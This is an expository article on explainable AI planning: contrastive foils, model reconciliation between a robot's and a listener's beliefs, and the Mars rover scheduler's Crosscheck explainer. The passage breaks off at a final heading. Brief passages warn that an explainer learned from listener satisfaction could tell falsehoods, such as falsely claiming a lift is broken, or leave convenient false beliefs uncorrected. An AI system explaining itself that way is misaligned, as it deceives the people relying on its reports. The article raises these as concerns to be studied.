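Tom's last move looks pointless, since both shelves are ready by then. The simplest way to explain it is with a causal link, which connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact. According to the last line of the PDDL action, shelf 1 becomes free when Tom arrives at shelf 2 at minute 13. Jerry has to go to shelf 1 to deliver pallet 2, and can't set off until it is free. The explainer can follow these links to the goal and answer, "Tom went to shelf 2 so that Jerry could deliver pallet 2 to shelf 1."

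Chakraborti and colleagues describe this as one of the best-known ways to answer "why is this action in the plan?" It needs no further planning, because the plan and the model already contain all the links. One system that uses such explanations helps people connect the parts of a home theatre.

But a causal link shows only that an action was useful. Tom could perhaps have fetched pallet 2 instead of getting out of Jerry's way, and the chain of links does not rule that out. To compare the two options, the explainer needs a second plan.

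### Turning the question into a constraint

Krarup and colleagues' program turns the listener's question into a constraint on the plan, adds it to the model, and runs the same planner again. It shows the new plan beside the old one, with the differences and costs highlighted. The listener can then ask about either plan.

To find out which constraints people would need, they showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven types:

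| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan, rather than not? | 75 | Leave out A |
| Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Keep the plan up to this point, then do B |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | Include A |
| Why is A before B, rather than after (or the reverse)? | 10 | Swap their order |
| Why is A outside this period, rather than only within it? | 6 | Allow A only in this period |
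| Why is A at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | Move A by at least that much |
| Why is A not done in this period? | 2 | Do A in this period, and at other times if useful |

In the most common type, the foil is the absence of the action. Almost any plain "why did it do that?" fits this type, so the study doesn't show that people usually have a particular alternative in mind. The participants also knew the model. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers used a planner to automate drilling, users first asked mostly about the model as a whole and became more likely to ask about particular actions once they understood and trusted it.

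The program can add most of these constraints with ordinary PDDL facts. To force Tom to load pallet 2, it creates a new fact, "Tom has loaded pallet 2", which only that action can make true, and adds this fact to the goal. To forbid an action, it starts with the fact "this has not been done", makes the action delete that fact, and adds the fact to the goal. The planner needs no changes. A separate program then checks the new plan against the original model.

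Any plan that satisfies the constraint also solves the original problem. If Π is the original problem, φ the constraint and C the cost of the lowest-cost plan, then C(Π with φ) ≥ C(Π). A foil therefore cannot cost less than an optimal plan, so if it costs less than the plan the agent chose, the agent's plan was not optimal.

### Six foils in the warehouse

Krarup and colleagues work through these questions about the 20-minute plan:

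| Question | Duration of the new plan |
|---|---|
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | 23.5 min |
| Why does Tom go to shelf 2? | 23.5 min |
| Why doesn't Tom set up shelf 4? | 23.0 min |
| Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2, rather than after? | 27.5 min |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at minute 8, rather than at least 8 minutes later? | 27.5 min |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 6 at minute 3, rather than load pallet 2? | No plan |

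The first two questions lead to the same new plan. Tom sets up both shelves, goes back to shelf 6 for pallet 2 and takes it to shelf 1. Meanwhile Jerry has to wait at shelf 5 until minute 19, because shelf 6 becomes free only when Tom reaches shelf 1. The answer to both questions is that the new plan would take 3.5 minutes longer.

The last foil makes the goal unreachable. At minute 3, Tom is at shelf 6 and Jerry is carrying pallet 1. If Tom loads pallet 2, both robots will be carrying pallets and no shelf will be set up. The robots can only unload at a shelf that has been set up, and they can't set one up while carrying a pallet.

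Loading pallet 2 at minute 13 therefore adds 3.5 minutes to Tom's plan, but loading it at minute 3 ruins the plan. A listener who asks "why didn't Tom pick up that pallet?" could mean either time.

The question about shelf 4 raises a different problem. In the new plan, Tom sets up shelf 4, as the constraint requires, but neither robot uses it, so we learn little from it about whether the shelf could have been useful. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, under which the forced action must contribute to the goal through a chain of causal links. The planner then produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom pointlessly puts pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again, which is enough to link setting up the shelf to the goal.

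A single new plan is also only one example of the alternative. Chakraborti and colleagues describe an approach by Eifler and colleagues that instead gives properties shared by every plan that fits the foil. For the hospital robot, the answer might be "every plan that uses the lift takes at least 9 minutes".

When no plan exists, there is nothing to compare, and Krarup and colleagues leave the explanation of such cases to others. One option in the survey is an "excuse", a change to the starting facts that would make the problem solvable. In the warehouse, the explainer could say that Tom could have loaded pallet 2 at minute 3 if shelf 6 had already been set up. Another option is to simplify the problem as far as possible while keeping it unsolvable, which makes the obstacle easier to see. Planners can also produce formal proofs that no plan exists, but these are more useful to developers than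 to ordinary users.

### Does it work on larger problems?

Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 12 standard planning problems about space station crews, lifts, and trucks and cranes. They generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, 840 in all, and replaced any question whose constraint made the problem provably unsolvable. The planner had three minutes per question, except on one slow problem, where it had six.

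The planner failed to find a plan for 86 of the 840 questions. It failed most often on questions that removed an action, leaving 30 of 120 unanswered. This is a practical weakness, because people had asked that type of question most often. Some of the removed actions may have been essential, in which case the right answer was that no plan exists, but the planner couldn't establish that either.

When the planner found an answer, it usually took about as long as it had for the original plan. The median delay was under 4 seconds for every problem. In a second test, the researchers added up to 12 constraints one after another, and 20 of the 30 problems still had a solution with all 12 in place.

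Some foils were better than the original plans. In one truck-and-crane problem, a randomly chosen replacement action led to a plan about a third shorter (171 time units instead of 256). The planner had not found the best plan in the time available.

"The other plan would take 3.5 minutes longer" is a good reason to prefer the original plan, but the planner may never have considered the other plan during its first search. If the planner stopped at the first plan that worked, like a hospital robot that takes the first acceptable route, the answer justifies the plan but doesn't faithfully explain why the planner chose it. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't directly answer questions about the planning process.

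They also asked 20 people to use the tool to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the two plans side by side without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a t-test on 20 people with this result, so the analysis probably treated each person's several ratings as independent. Both groups received alternative plans, so the study tested the highlighting rather than whether contrastive answers help.

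People in the first group still wanted to know the logic behind the plan, and one asked for an explanation as a sentence. The tool could show them that keeping Tom away from shelf 2 adds 3.5 minutes, but they had to work out that Tom would be in Jerry's way. The causal link supplies that reason, so the two methods would work well together.

### When quantities change continuously

Fuel, battery charge and temperature change gradually, even while the agent does nothing. A "hybrid system" combines such changes with discrete actions. PDDL+, an extension of the planning language PDDL, describes hybrid systems using processes, which change a quantity for as long as some condition holds, and events, which happen automatically when their conditions are met.

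*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the method of Krarup and colleagues to these problems. The main example is a car that must travel at least 30 units of distance and come to a stop within 50 units of time. One action raises its acceleration by 1 and another lowers it by 1, and the acceleration must stay between −1 and 1. A process updates the speed and distance continuously. The planner has the car speed up for 1 unit of time, cruise for 30 and brake for 1, so the plan takes 32 units.

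The car could start braking at infinitely many moments, so an explainer can't list all the alternatives, but it can turn the question into a constraint. For "why slow down at time 1 and not later?", Sarwar adds the condition that the clock must have passed 1 before the car slows down. The resulting plan takes only 18 units, because the car reaches a higher speed before it cruises.

Sarwar also allows the question "why not a shorter plan?" and repeats it after each answer. The duration falls from 32 to 31.5, then to 18, and after several more rounds to 10.95, where the planner finds nothing shorter. A short calculation confirms that this is the minimum. The fastest plan accelerates for half the time and brakes for the other half. If each half lasts t, the car covers t² units in total, so covering 30 units takes t = √30 and a total time of 2√30, or about 10.95.

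The original plan therefore took 32 units, almost three times as long as necessary. The planner returned it because it only had to find a plan of at most 50 units, and no fact about the car explains the extra time.

"No plan found" is also harder to interpret in a hybrid system. Sarwar points out that no general procedure can decide whether a hybrid planning problem has a solution, so a planner may fail even though a plan exists. In one test, three planners had to work out how to keep a generator running for 1,000 units of time by refuelling it from spare tanks. Two of them ran out of time or memory before finding even an original plan to explain.

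Sarwar's partial remedy is to loosen every limit in the model slightly and check whether the goal can be reached within a fixed number of steps. The looser model allows everything the original does, so if the goal cannot be reached within that many steps in the looser model, it cannot be in the original either, though a longer plan might still exist.

### The plan that nobody carried out

One of Sarwar's examples shows how a missing constraint can distort an answer. The question is what would happen if the car accelerated a second time instead of slowing down. The new plan takes 12 units, 20 fewer than the original. But the car is already at its maximum acceleration when the second increase begins. Sarwar removed that limit from the replacement action because the two increases could not otherwise follow each other. Under the original rules, the new plan is impossible, and the correct answer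 is that the car was already accelerating as hard as it could.

A check against the original model, like the one Krarup and colleagues use, would catch this error because that model still contains the limit, but it can't catch violations of a constraint that the model never contained.

Suppose that the hospital's lift opens onto a door that is locked at night, and a robot has to wait 6 minutes for a porter to open it. The robot's model doesn't include the door. One night the robot takes the ramp and says that the lift would have taken 9 minutes instead of 7. With the wait, the lift would have taken 15 minutes, 8 more than the ramp.

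The answer is faithful, since the robot did compare 7 minutes for the ramp with 9 for the lift. The robot went up the ramp in 7 minutes, as predicted, so its log won't show that anything is wrong. The figure for the lift is a prediction about a trip the robot never made. Restoring the robot's record and rerunning the decision would produce the same 9 minutes, because the robot would use the same model.

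The hospital would discover the error only if the robot took the lift at night. On a night with a 1-minute queue, the model predicts 5 minutes for the lift, so the robot takes it, waits for the porter and arrives after 11. The late arrival shows that something is missing from the model. Where queues are usually long, the robot may never take the lift at night. An omitted constraint can make the foil look better than it is and still stay hidden, as long as the foil never looks good enough for the robot to choose.

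The size of the difference can matter even when the robot has made the right choice. A manager who wants to keep the ramp clear for wheelchairs might send the robot by lift every night if that added 2 minutes, but not if it added 8. Krarup and colleagues intend their tool for this kind of decision, since a user can adopt the alternative plan if it seems better.

The same tool lets people add what they know. A nurse who has seen the locked door can ask for a plan that avoids the lift at night, and the planner will apply that constraint. But the nurse has to notice the problem first, and the constraint can use only terms already in the model. The nurse can rule out the lift after 10 p.m. if the model includes the time of day, but can't rule it out for when the porter is away unless someone has added the porter.

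## What if the listener believes something different about the world?

The nurse who has seen the locked door knows something the robot doesn't. The reverse is also common. If a nurse hasn't heard about the queue, the robot will only puzzle her by saying that the lift would have taken longer.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call an explanation that relies only on the agent's own model a "soliloquy". They propose model reconciliation instead, in which the explainer compares the agent's model with the listener's and corrects the beliefs that make the listener think another plan is better. Krarup and colleagues suggest that their own method, which adds the foil to the agent's model as a constraint, could count as a special case of model reconciliation in which the agent's model changes temporarily.

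### The smallest correction that works

The method starts with a plan π that is optimal in the agent's model but not in the listener's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model. These can change the starting facts, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. Each correction must agree with the agent's model, so the explainer can't invent facts.

Let M′ be the listener's model after the corrections, C(π, M′) the cost of the agent's plan π in that model, and C*(M′) the cost of the lowest-cost plan in it. An explanation is complete if C(π, M′) = C*(M′), so the listener can no longer find a better plan. A minimal complete explanation achieves this equality with the fewest corrections.

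Suppose the hospital robot has taken the 7-minute ramp because the queue makes the lift take 9 minutes. The nurse doesn't know about the queue, thinks the ramp takes 8 minutes instead of 7, and thinks a closed 10-minute corridor is open.

| What the robot tells her | Ramp | Lift | Corridor | Best route in her model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 min | 4 min | 10 min | Lift |
| The ramp takes 7 minutes | 7 min | 4 min | 10 min | Lift |
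| The corridor is closed | 8 min | 4 min | – | Lift |
| Both of these facts | 7 min | 4 min | – | Lift |
| The lift has a 5-minute queue | 8 min | 9 min | 10 min | Ramp |
| All three facts | 7 min | 9 min | – | Ramp |

The queue alone is enough, so the minimal complete explanation contains one correction out of a possible three.

Chakraborti and colleagues compare this with two simpler methods. One gives the listener every difference between the models, which always works but can take a long time to read. The other gives only the differences that concern actions in the agent's plan. In this example, the nurse would learn only how long the ramp really takes, and would still think the lift was better.

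The shortest explanation justifies the plan, but it leaves the nurse believing that the ramp saved 1 minute instead of 2 and that the closed corridor is open. She might then send a porter down that corridor.

### When a later fact undoes the explanation

Any mistaken beliefs that remain can also cause the explanation to fail later. Suppose another nurse knows that the corridor is closed but also doesn't know about the queue for the lift. She thinks the ramp takes 10 minutes and the lift ride takes 6. When the robot mentions the queue, she works out that the lift would have taken 11 minutes and accepts the ramp. The next day she times the lift ride at only 4 minutes. She now thinks the lift would have taken 9 minutes in total, so the ramp looks like a mistake again, even though everything she has learned is true.

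An explanation is monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. To give this nurse a monotonic explanation, the robot would have to mention both the queue and the ramp's real duration. She would then compare the ramp's 7 minutes with 11, and later with 9, so the ramp would stay the best route.

A minimal monotonic explanation is never shorter than a minimal complete one, but it doesn't necessarily contain the complete one. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The robot plans to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down, but its operator thinks it can move straight away.

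The minimal complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the operator later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate action to lower it, and the plan will seem wrong again. The minimal monotonic explanation contains two other facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

### Searching through possible models

To find a minimal complete explanation, the program starts with the listener's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. It runs a planner on each corrected model and stops when no plan beats the agent's. It saves time by first trying corrections to actions in the agent's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the listener. For the first nurse, it would try the ramp and the lift before the corridor.

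To find a monotonic explanation, the program works backwards from the agent's model. It looks for the largest set of corrections that the agent can leave out without any of them being able to undo the explanation later. If leaving out a set makes another plan look better than the agent's, the program can skip every larger set that contains those corrections.

With n differences there are 2ⁿ possible models, so ten differences give 1,024. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from standard planning problems. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, the minimal complete explanations had two or three corrections and the monotonic ones had three to five. In four logistics problems with five differences, even the minimal complete explanations needed four or five corrections.

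The search for complete explanations took much longer as the number of differences grew. In another set of block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. The researchers also tried replacing the test for the best plan with quicker checks. In two of the logistics problems, this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but the program returned only three corrections, and a complete explanation needs at least five.

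*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) later used a logic solver in the exact search for the smallest explanations. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, describe this approach as faster than earlier ones.

### Do people explain plans this way?

In a 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea on people. In the first of two studies, each participant played a robot inside a damaged building. They saw a route on an accurate map and a teammate's map that showed rubble in the wrong places. They had to mark corrections on the teammate's map to show that the route worked and was the best one.

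Twelve people explained 12 routes each under these instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Ten other people, who were also asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimal complete explanations. This suggests people can find such explanations but don't prefer them unless they have a reason to be brief. The maps didn't differ much, so listing every difference took little effort.

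Participants were instructed to correct the map, so the study can't show whether they would have chosen to explain that way. But they were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added explanations in their own words. Some compared the cost of the route with that of particular alternatives, as a contrastive explanation does. Others left out facts that the teammate could infer from a finished journey. For example, if the robot has already come through a corridor, the teammate can tell that rubble wasn't blocking it.

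In the second study, 27 people played the robot's commander. Each saw 12 maps that might be out of date, with a route for each, and judged whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which gave all the differences between their map and the robot's, a minimal set of them, or only those that concerned the robot's route. People who asked for one usually judged the route correctly. But after a full or minimal explanation, the right answer was always that the route was the best possible, so people could have done well by trusting the robot. Stronger evidence is that people also generally judged correctly when the explanation covered only the robot's route and could show only that the route worked.

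A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the listener expects. In this study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. If the hospital robot did what its listener expected, it would join the queue and arrive 2 minutes later.

### What if the listener can't work out the best plan?

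Model reconciliation assumes that listeners with the right facts can find the best plan as well as the planner can. This is reasonable for a nurse comparing three routes, but less so for someone trying to understand the plan for the two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry. That person could know every travel time and rule in the warehouse and still not see why Tom goes to shelf 2. Their model would be identical to the planner's, so the method would have nothing to correct and would produce no explanation.

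In the second study, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort of planning and partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution. A correct judgement earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. Asking therefore improved the expected score whenever an explanation would raise the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points (5 divided by 70).

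Participants knew that their maps could be wrong, so even a perfect planner might have asked. The requests are therefore weak evidence that people planned badly. The numbers are also uncertain, because the paper counts 382 cases in which the route needed explaining, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced at most 324.

The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues treats a listener's limited reasoning as a separate problem, called inference reconciliation. The explainer can help by answering questions about particular alternatives, simplifying the model, or dividing the task into smaller goals. Explaining the causal link between Tom's move and Jerry's delivery helps in this way, since it points out a consequence of facts the listener may already know. The survey also cites evidence that people value some explanations more than others of the same length, so counting corrections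 isn't enough to find the best one.

Assuming optimality is also a problem for the agent. Sarwar notes that no general procedure can find optimal plans for hybrid systems, and questions whether explanations need them. The 2017 paper suggests a looser test for people with different reasoning abilities, such as accepting a plan that is close to the best or among the best few.

### Where does the listener's model come from?

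The original method needs a complete model of the listener's beliefs, written in the same planning language as the agent's own model. The hospital robot would need to know how long the nurse thinks each route takes and which routes she thinks are open. Beliefs may also differ between listeners, and Ho and Tran point out that a person's model can change without the robot knowing.

Watching the nurse work won't necessarily reveal how the nurse models the robot. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) explains that a person's behaviour shows how they model their own task, but the explainer needs their model of the robot. A nurse who runs up the stairs every day may not know how fast the robot climbs a ramp.

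One solution is to find an explanation that works for every possible listener. If the robot doesn't know which of the three mistakes the first nurse makes, if any, the nurse could hold any of eight sets of beliefs. Mentioning the queue works for all eight, because the ramp is then the fastest route at 7 or 8 minutes, while the lift takes 9 and the corridor takes 10 or is closed.

Sreedharan and colleagues check the agent's plan against two extreme models instead of every possible one. The most permissive model includes every helpful fact the listener might believe and none of the possible obstacles, while the strictest includes every possible obstacle and none of those helpful facts. If the plan works in the strictest model, it works in all of them. If no plan beats it in the most permissive model, none beats it in any other, because any plan that works in another model also works in the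 most permissive one.

This assumes that the robot has listed everything the listener might be wrong about. It can also lead the robot to tell people what they already know. In one example from the book, a rescue robot is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, which gives 16 possible models. The explanation that covers all of them has three corrections, one of which the commander doesn't need.

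The robot can avoid this by asking questions first. In the same example, it asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the answer is yes, the robot's plan is the best in every remaining model, so the robot doesn't need to explain it. But this approach can leave false beliefs in place when they favour the robot's plan. A nurse who wrongly thinks the lift is broken already believes the ramp is best, so the robot would have no reason to correct her. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that some people might see this as lying by omission.

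The listener's question is also evidence of what they believe. In four of the eight possible models, the nurse knows about the queue and the ramp is already her best route. If she reasons well, her question about the ramp therefore suggests that she hasn't heard about the queue. The 2020 survey describes a method that estimates a listener's model from the foil in this way.

### Finding the difference through dialogue

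Ho and Tran's robot starts without any model of the listener and learns about it through conversation. It proposes a plan, and the listener accepts it, says why it wouldn't work, or offers a better one. The robot then suggests a correction and tries again.

In their example, block A is on block B, and the goal is to put B on A. The robot's plan has four steps: take A off B, put A down, pick up B, and put it on A. The listener thinks the last step is enough. The robot explains that it must be holding B first, so the listener suggests picking up B and putting it on A. The robot explains that it can't pick up B while something is on top of it, and the listener accepts the original plan.

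The listener still doesn't know that A must be on B before the robot can take it off B. The mistake goes unnoticed because it doesn't produce a shorter plan for this task, but it could cause a disagreement about another task. Agreement on a plan therefore doesn't show that the two models match.

In tests on 12 planning problems, with several kinds of errors introduced into the listener's model, the dialogues took between one and seven rounds. One explanation contained 41 corrections. The listener in these tests was another planning program, which found an optimal plan whenever it needed one and interpreted every message correctly. The method also assumes that both sides are truthful and use the same terms. A real person might be able to follow the conversation about two blocks, but probably not an explanation with 41 corrections.

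### Learning from other listeners

A robot can also learn which facts helped similar people, without working out what any of them believed. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) tried this with a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes detours to a docking station, which is used both to recharge the robot and to inspect fragile boxes. The researchers showed people the robot's journeys, gave them facts about it in random order, and asked which of its steps made sense.

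The researchers recruited 45 people and excluded seven who had found nothing puzzling in the first journey. A simple program trained on the other 38 people's answers predicted whether a step would make sense, with an average score of 0.935 in repeated tests on data it had not been trained on. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps puzzled people, because a program can score well by always predicting the more common answer.

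The program predicted that people would understand the detour once they knew that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, even if nobody told them that this box was fragile, since they could work that out themselves. The minimal complete explanation would have included both facts, because the formal method assumes that listeners change only the beliefs the explainer corrects. Real listeners are better at inferring unstated facts than the method assumes, though they may be worse at planning.

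The approach requires earlier listeners whose knowledge is similar to the current listener's. The researchers made this likely by giving everyone the same instructions and a short test before the experiment. They suggest sorting more varied users into groups, but the robot would then have to work out each new person's group.

Learning what satisfies people also makes dishonesty easier. As Sreedharan and colleagues point out, a program that learns this way has no built-in reason to prefer true statements. Falsely telling the nurse that the lift was broken would make her accept the ramp just as quickly as telling her about the queue. The original method rules this out by requiring every correction to agree with the agent's model, and a learned version needs the same restriction.

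In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) instead estimate one person's beliefs during a conversation. Their program, Persona, assigns a probability to each set of beliefs the person might have and updates it after every argument. In one example, two of eight equally likely sets support the program's argument. The person rates their confidence in the argument at 0.6, which Persona converts to a combined probability of 0.67 for those two sets. Each of the two rises from 0.125 to about 0.335, and each of the other six falls to about 0.055.

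The conversion is needed because people use confidence ratings differently, and Persona adjusts it for each person. The researchers tested this with 184 people who debated a program about whether an invented venue would suit a company event. After each round, participants ranked four possible views of the venue by how well each matched their own.

Persona predicted these rankings better than a version without the conversion in rounds two to four (p-values from 0.003 to 0.047), but not in round five (p = 0.43). It was also no better at estimating which arguments people believed (p = 0.57). The study didn't involve explaining plans, which Tang and colleagues leave for future work. Persona also needs the person and the program to share a formal language, but a nurse would ask her question in ordinary English.

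### Can a language model infer what the listener believes?

A language model can match the words in a user's question to the terms a robot uses. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", the language model looks for a matching object in the robot's records, where it might be called "green_mug". The system then checks whether the robot has information about this kind of object, has located one nearby, has learned the action, and has met the action's preconditions. It gives the first failed check as the explanation.

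This avoids modelling everything the user believes, because the question already shows that they expect the robot to see a cup and be able to grasp it. In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system's explanations were correct every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when a precondition was unmet.

Many of the errors came from unusual names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary raised accuracy for unmet preconditions from 79% to 92%, although this part of the test covered only 11 situations. The language model was a small one that runs on a local computer, so a stronger one might need less help. It did considerably worse when given a camera image but no access to the robot's records, so it still depended on the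 robot's own models to explain the failure.

The system can explain why the robot can't do something, but not yet why one plan is better than another. Questions that compare plans reveal less about what the listener believes. "Why can't you grasp the cup?" shows that the user thinks there is a cup within reach. "Why didn't you take the lift?" shows that the nurse expected the lift to be better, but not whether she is unaware of the queue or greatly overestimates how long the ramp takes. A language model could guess which, but the robot might still have to ask her.

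The listener may also be right and the agent wrong. The original method always moves the listener's model towards the agent's, so if a faulty sensor detects a queue that isn't there, the robot will pass the mistake on to the nurse. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes corrections in both directions. When the person objects to something, or does something the robot didn't expect, the robot uses a language model to judge which of them is missing a fact. It then either updates its own model or tells the person the fact and asks them to repeat it, to check that they have understood.

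Moorman and colleagues describe a planned experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but report no results. Both would start with facts that are correct but incomplete, so the right answer would be their combined knowledge. The experiment therefore wouldn't test what happens when their beliefs contradict each other.

If the wheelchair robot says that it can't put something in the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the robot changes its record to match. This works well when the robot's sensors are wrong and the user is looking at the microwave. Accepting corrections would be riskier in the hospital. A nurse who walked past the lift ten minutes ago, before the queue formed, might tell the robot that nobody is waiting. If the robot accepted her correction, it would replace a true belief with a false one and join the queue.

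## How much work does a precise model take?

Every explainer described so far needs an environment model that somebody has to write, test and keep up to date. This is a small job for a warehouse with two robots and six shelves. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, shows what the job involves for a much more complicated machine. Its engineers have published detailed accounts of the software that schedules the rover's activities and of a tool that explains the schedules.

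This software is a scheduler, which means it receives a list of activities and works out when each one can happen. It doesn't choose actions to reach a goal, as a planner would. The goals in its model are the activities the mission team wants completed, such as a drive, a set of photographs or a rock sample. One version, Copilot, runs on Earth. Another, which engineers call the onboard planner although it only schedules, uses the same core algorithm and has run on the rover since October 2023.

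### What does the scheduler need for each activity?

People who write a schedule by hand can rely on what they already know, for instance that the rover's arm can't be in two places at once. The scheduler has only what its model contains. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, list the information it needs for each activity:

| Information | What it determines |
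|---|---|
| Priority | The order in which the scheduler places activities |
| Predicted duration | How long a gap the activity needs |
| Exclusive resources | Which activities can't overlap, such as two that both use the arm |
| Energy, power and data | How fast the activity drains the battery, its highest power use, and how much data it produces |
| Time windows | When the activity may start and, optionally, the preferred time |
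| Dependencies | Which other activities must succeed first |
| Required states and effects | What must be true of the rover beforehand (for example, that the drill is stowed) and what the activity changes |
| Radio compatibility | Which radio sessions the activity can overlap with |
| Heating | Which parts must be warm before and during the activity |

The required states and effects are the preconditions and effects of the earlier planning models. Most of the other entries concern time and energy.

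*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the constraints on a rover's activities. A set of remote observations should take 53 minutes, must happen between 11:30 and 13:30, and needs a warm mast and cameras. A drive must follow these observations, needs warm wheel motors, and can't overlap with a radio session. The rover must then photograph its new location after the drive.

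Heating makes even a short activity complicated to schedule. The scheduler has to add a period of preheating, which takes longer at colder times of day, and then keep the part warm until the activity ends. Many activities also require the rover's computer to be awake. While awake, it uses more energy than the rover's generator supplies, so the battery charges only when the rover is asleep. The scheduler therefore also has to plan periods of waking and sleep, each with a minimum length. Throughout the plan, the battery must not fall below a set level, and total power use must not exceed a limit.

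This list doesn't record why anyone wants an activity. An explainer could use it to work out that the rover is warming its wheel motors so that it can drive, but not that the rover is driving to a rock that might preserve signs of ancient life. That goal exists only in the minds and documents of the people who requested the drive.

### Why isn't my activity in the schedule?

The scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. Trying other arrangements would take too long on the rover, where the scheduler runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop. An activity can therefore be left out of the schedule even though a different order would have left room for it.

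Agrawal and colleagues built a tool called Crosscheck to explain such failures. The foil is a schedule that includes the missing activity. When the program finds no plan that fits the foil, a case that Krarup and colleagues leave to others, Crosscheck looks for whatever blocked the activity.

Crosscheck first finds which higher-priority activity took the failed activity's last possible place. Suppose a drilling activity is 16th in the order of priority and can't be scheduled. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the first 7 activities and the drilling, which now fits. The drilling doesn't fit after the first 11 activities, but it does after the first 9 and after the first 10, so the 11th activity took the last possible place. This binary search halves the number of candidates with each run, so four runs are enough here.

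Binary search works only if adding more activities never makes it possible to schedule one that has failed. This isn't always true, because one activity can put the rover into a state that another needs. For example, if two higher-priority activities could each stow the drill and the first fails, a test that includes only the first would make the drilling activity wrongly appear to be impossible already. Crosscheck avoids this by ignoring such a requirement until the list includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

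Next, Crosscheck looks for the smallest set of constraints that can't all hold together. For each type of constraint, it works out the periods in which the activity could run, and then checks where these periods overlap. Suppose that the drilling takes 30 minutes:

| Constraints | Periods they allow | Room for 30 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | 10:00–12:45 | Yes |
| Drive has finished | From 10:45 | Yes |
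| Arm is free | 9:00–11:00 and from 12:30 | Yes |
| Window and drive | 10:45–12:45 | Yes |
| Window and arm | 10:00–11:00 and 12:30–12:45 | Yes |
| Drive and arm | 10:45–11:00 and from 12:30 | Yes |
| All three | 10:45–11:00 and 12:30–12:45 | No |

Any two of these constraints leave enough time, but all three leave only two 15-minute gaps. Crosscheck would report the three together. The user could then fix the problem by extending the time window to 13:00 or by having the drive finish at 10:30.

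In the worst case, the work this search takes grows in proportion to n × 2ⁿ, where n is the number of constraints. That would be unworkable for hundreds of constraints, but Crosscheck first merges constraints of the same type. Only seven types are involved at this stage, so it checks at most 127 combinations. The largest conflict Agrawal and colleagues found in realistic plans had three constraints. They mention a faster algorithm, but this step wasn't what limited Crosscheck's speed.

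An activity can pass all these checks and still fail because of the battery, the power limit, the sleep schedule or the heating. The scheduler then reports what went wrong at each time it tried, and Crosscheck shows all the reasons. A low battery usually has many causes, so Crosscheck also ranks the earlier activities by the energy they used. In one example, heating was the best place to look for ways to save energy, because heating the driving motors had used about 836 kilojoules and heating the arm 583, while keeping the rover awake had used only 11.

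The people who plan the rover's activities tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions while it was under development. Agrawal and colleagues, who developed the tool, report that these users could usually tell what to change by reading the notes attached to a failed activity. But terms such as "valid intervals" were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and new users would need more training. The developers give no success rates and did not compare planning with and without the tool. However, the users were doing their own jobs, whereas the volunteers in most studies of explanations judge invented scenarios.

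Agrawal and colleagues also describe some faults. The energy ranking included activities from before the battery was last full, although these can't have caused a later shortage. Crosscheck identified the conflicting constraints but didn't suggest a specific change, such as adding 15 minutes to the time window.

More fundamentally, Crosscheck explains only why activities are missing. If the model lacks a constraint, the scheduler may place an activity at an impossible time, and Crosscheck then has nothing to explain. Agrawal and colleagues write that users can usually infer the missing constraint by looking at the schedule. This is plausible for specialists, but it requires users to already know something the model doesn't contain.

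### Why does the rover keep rescheduling?

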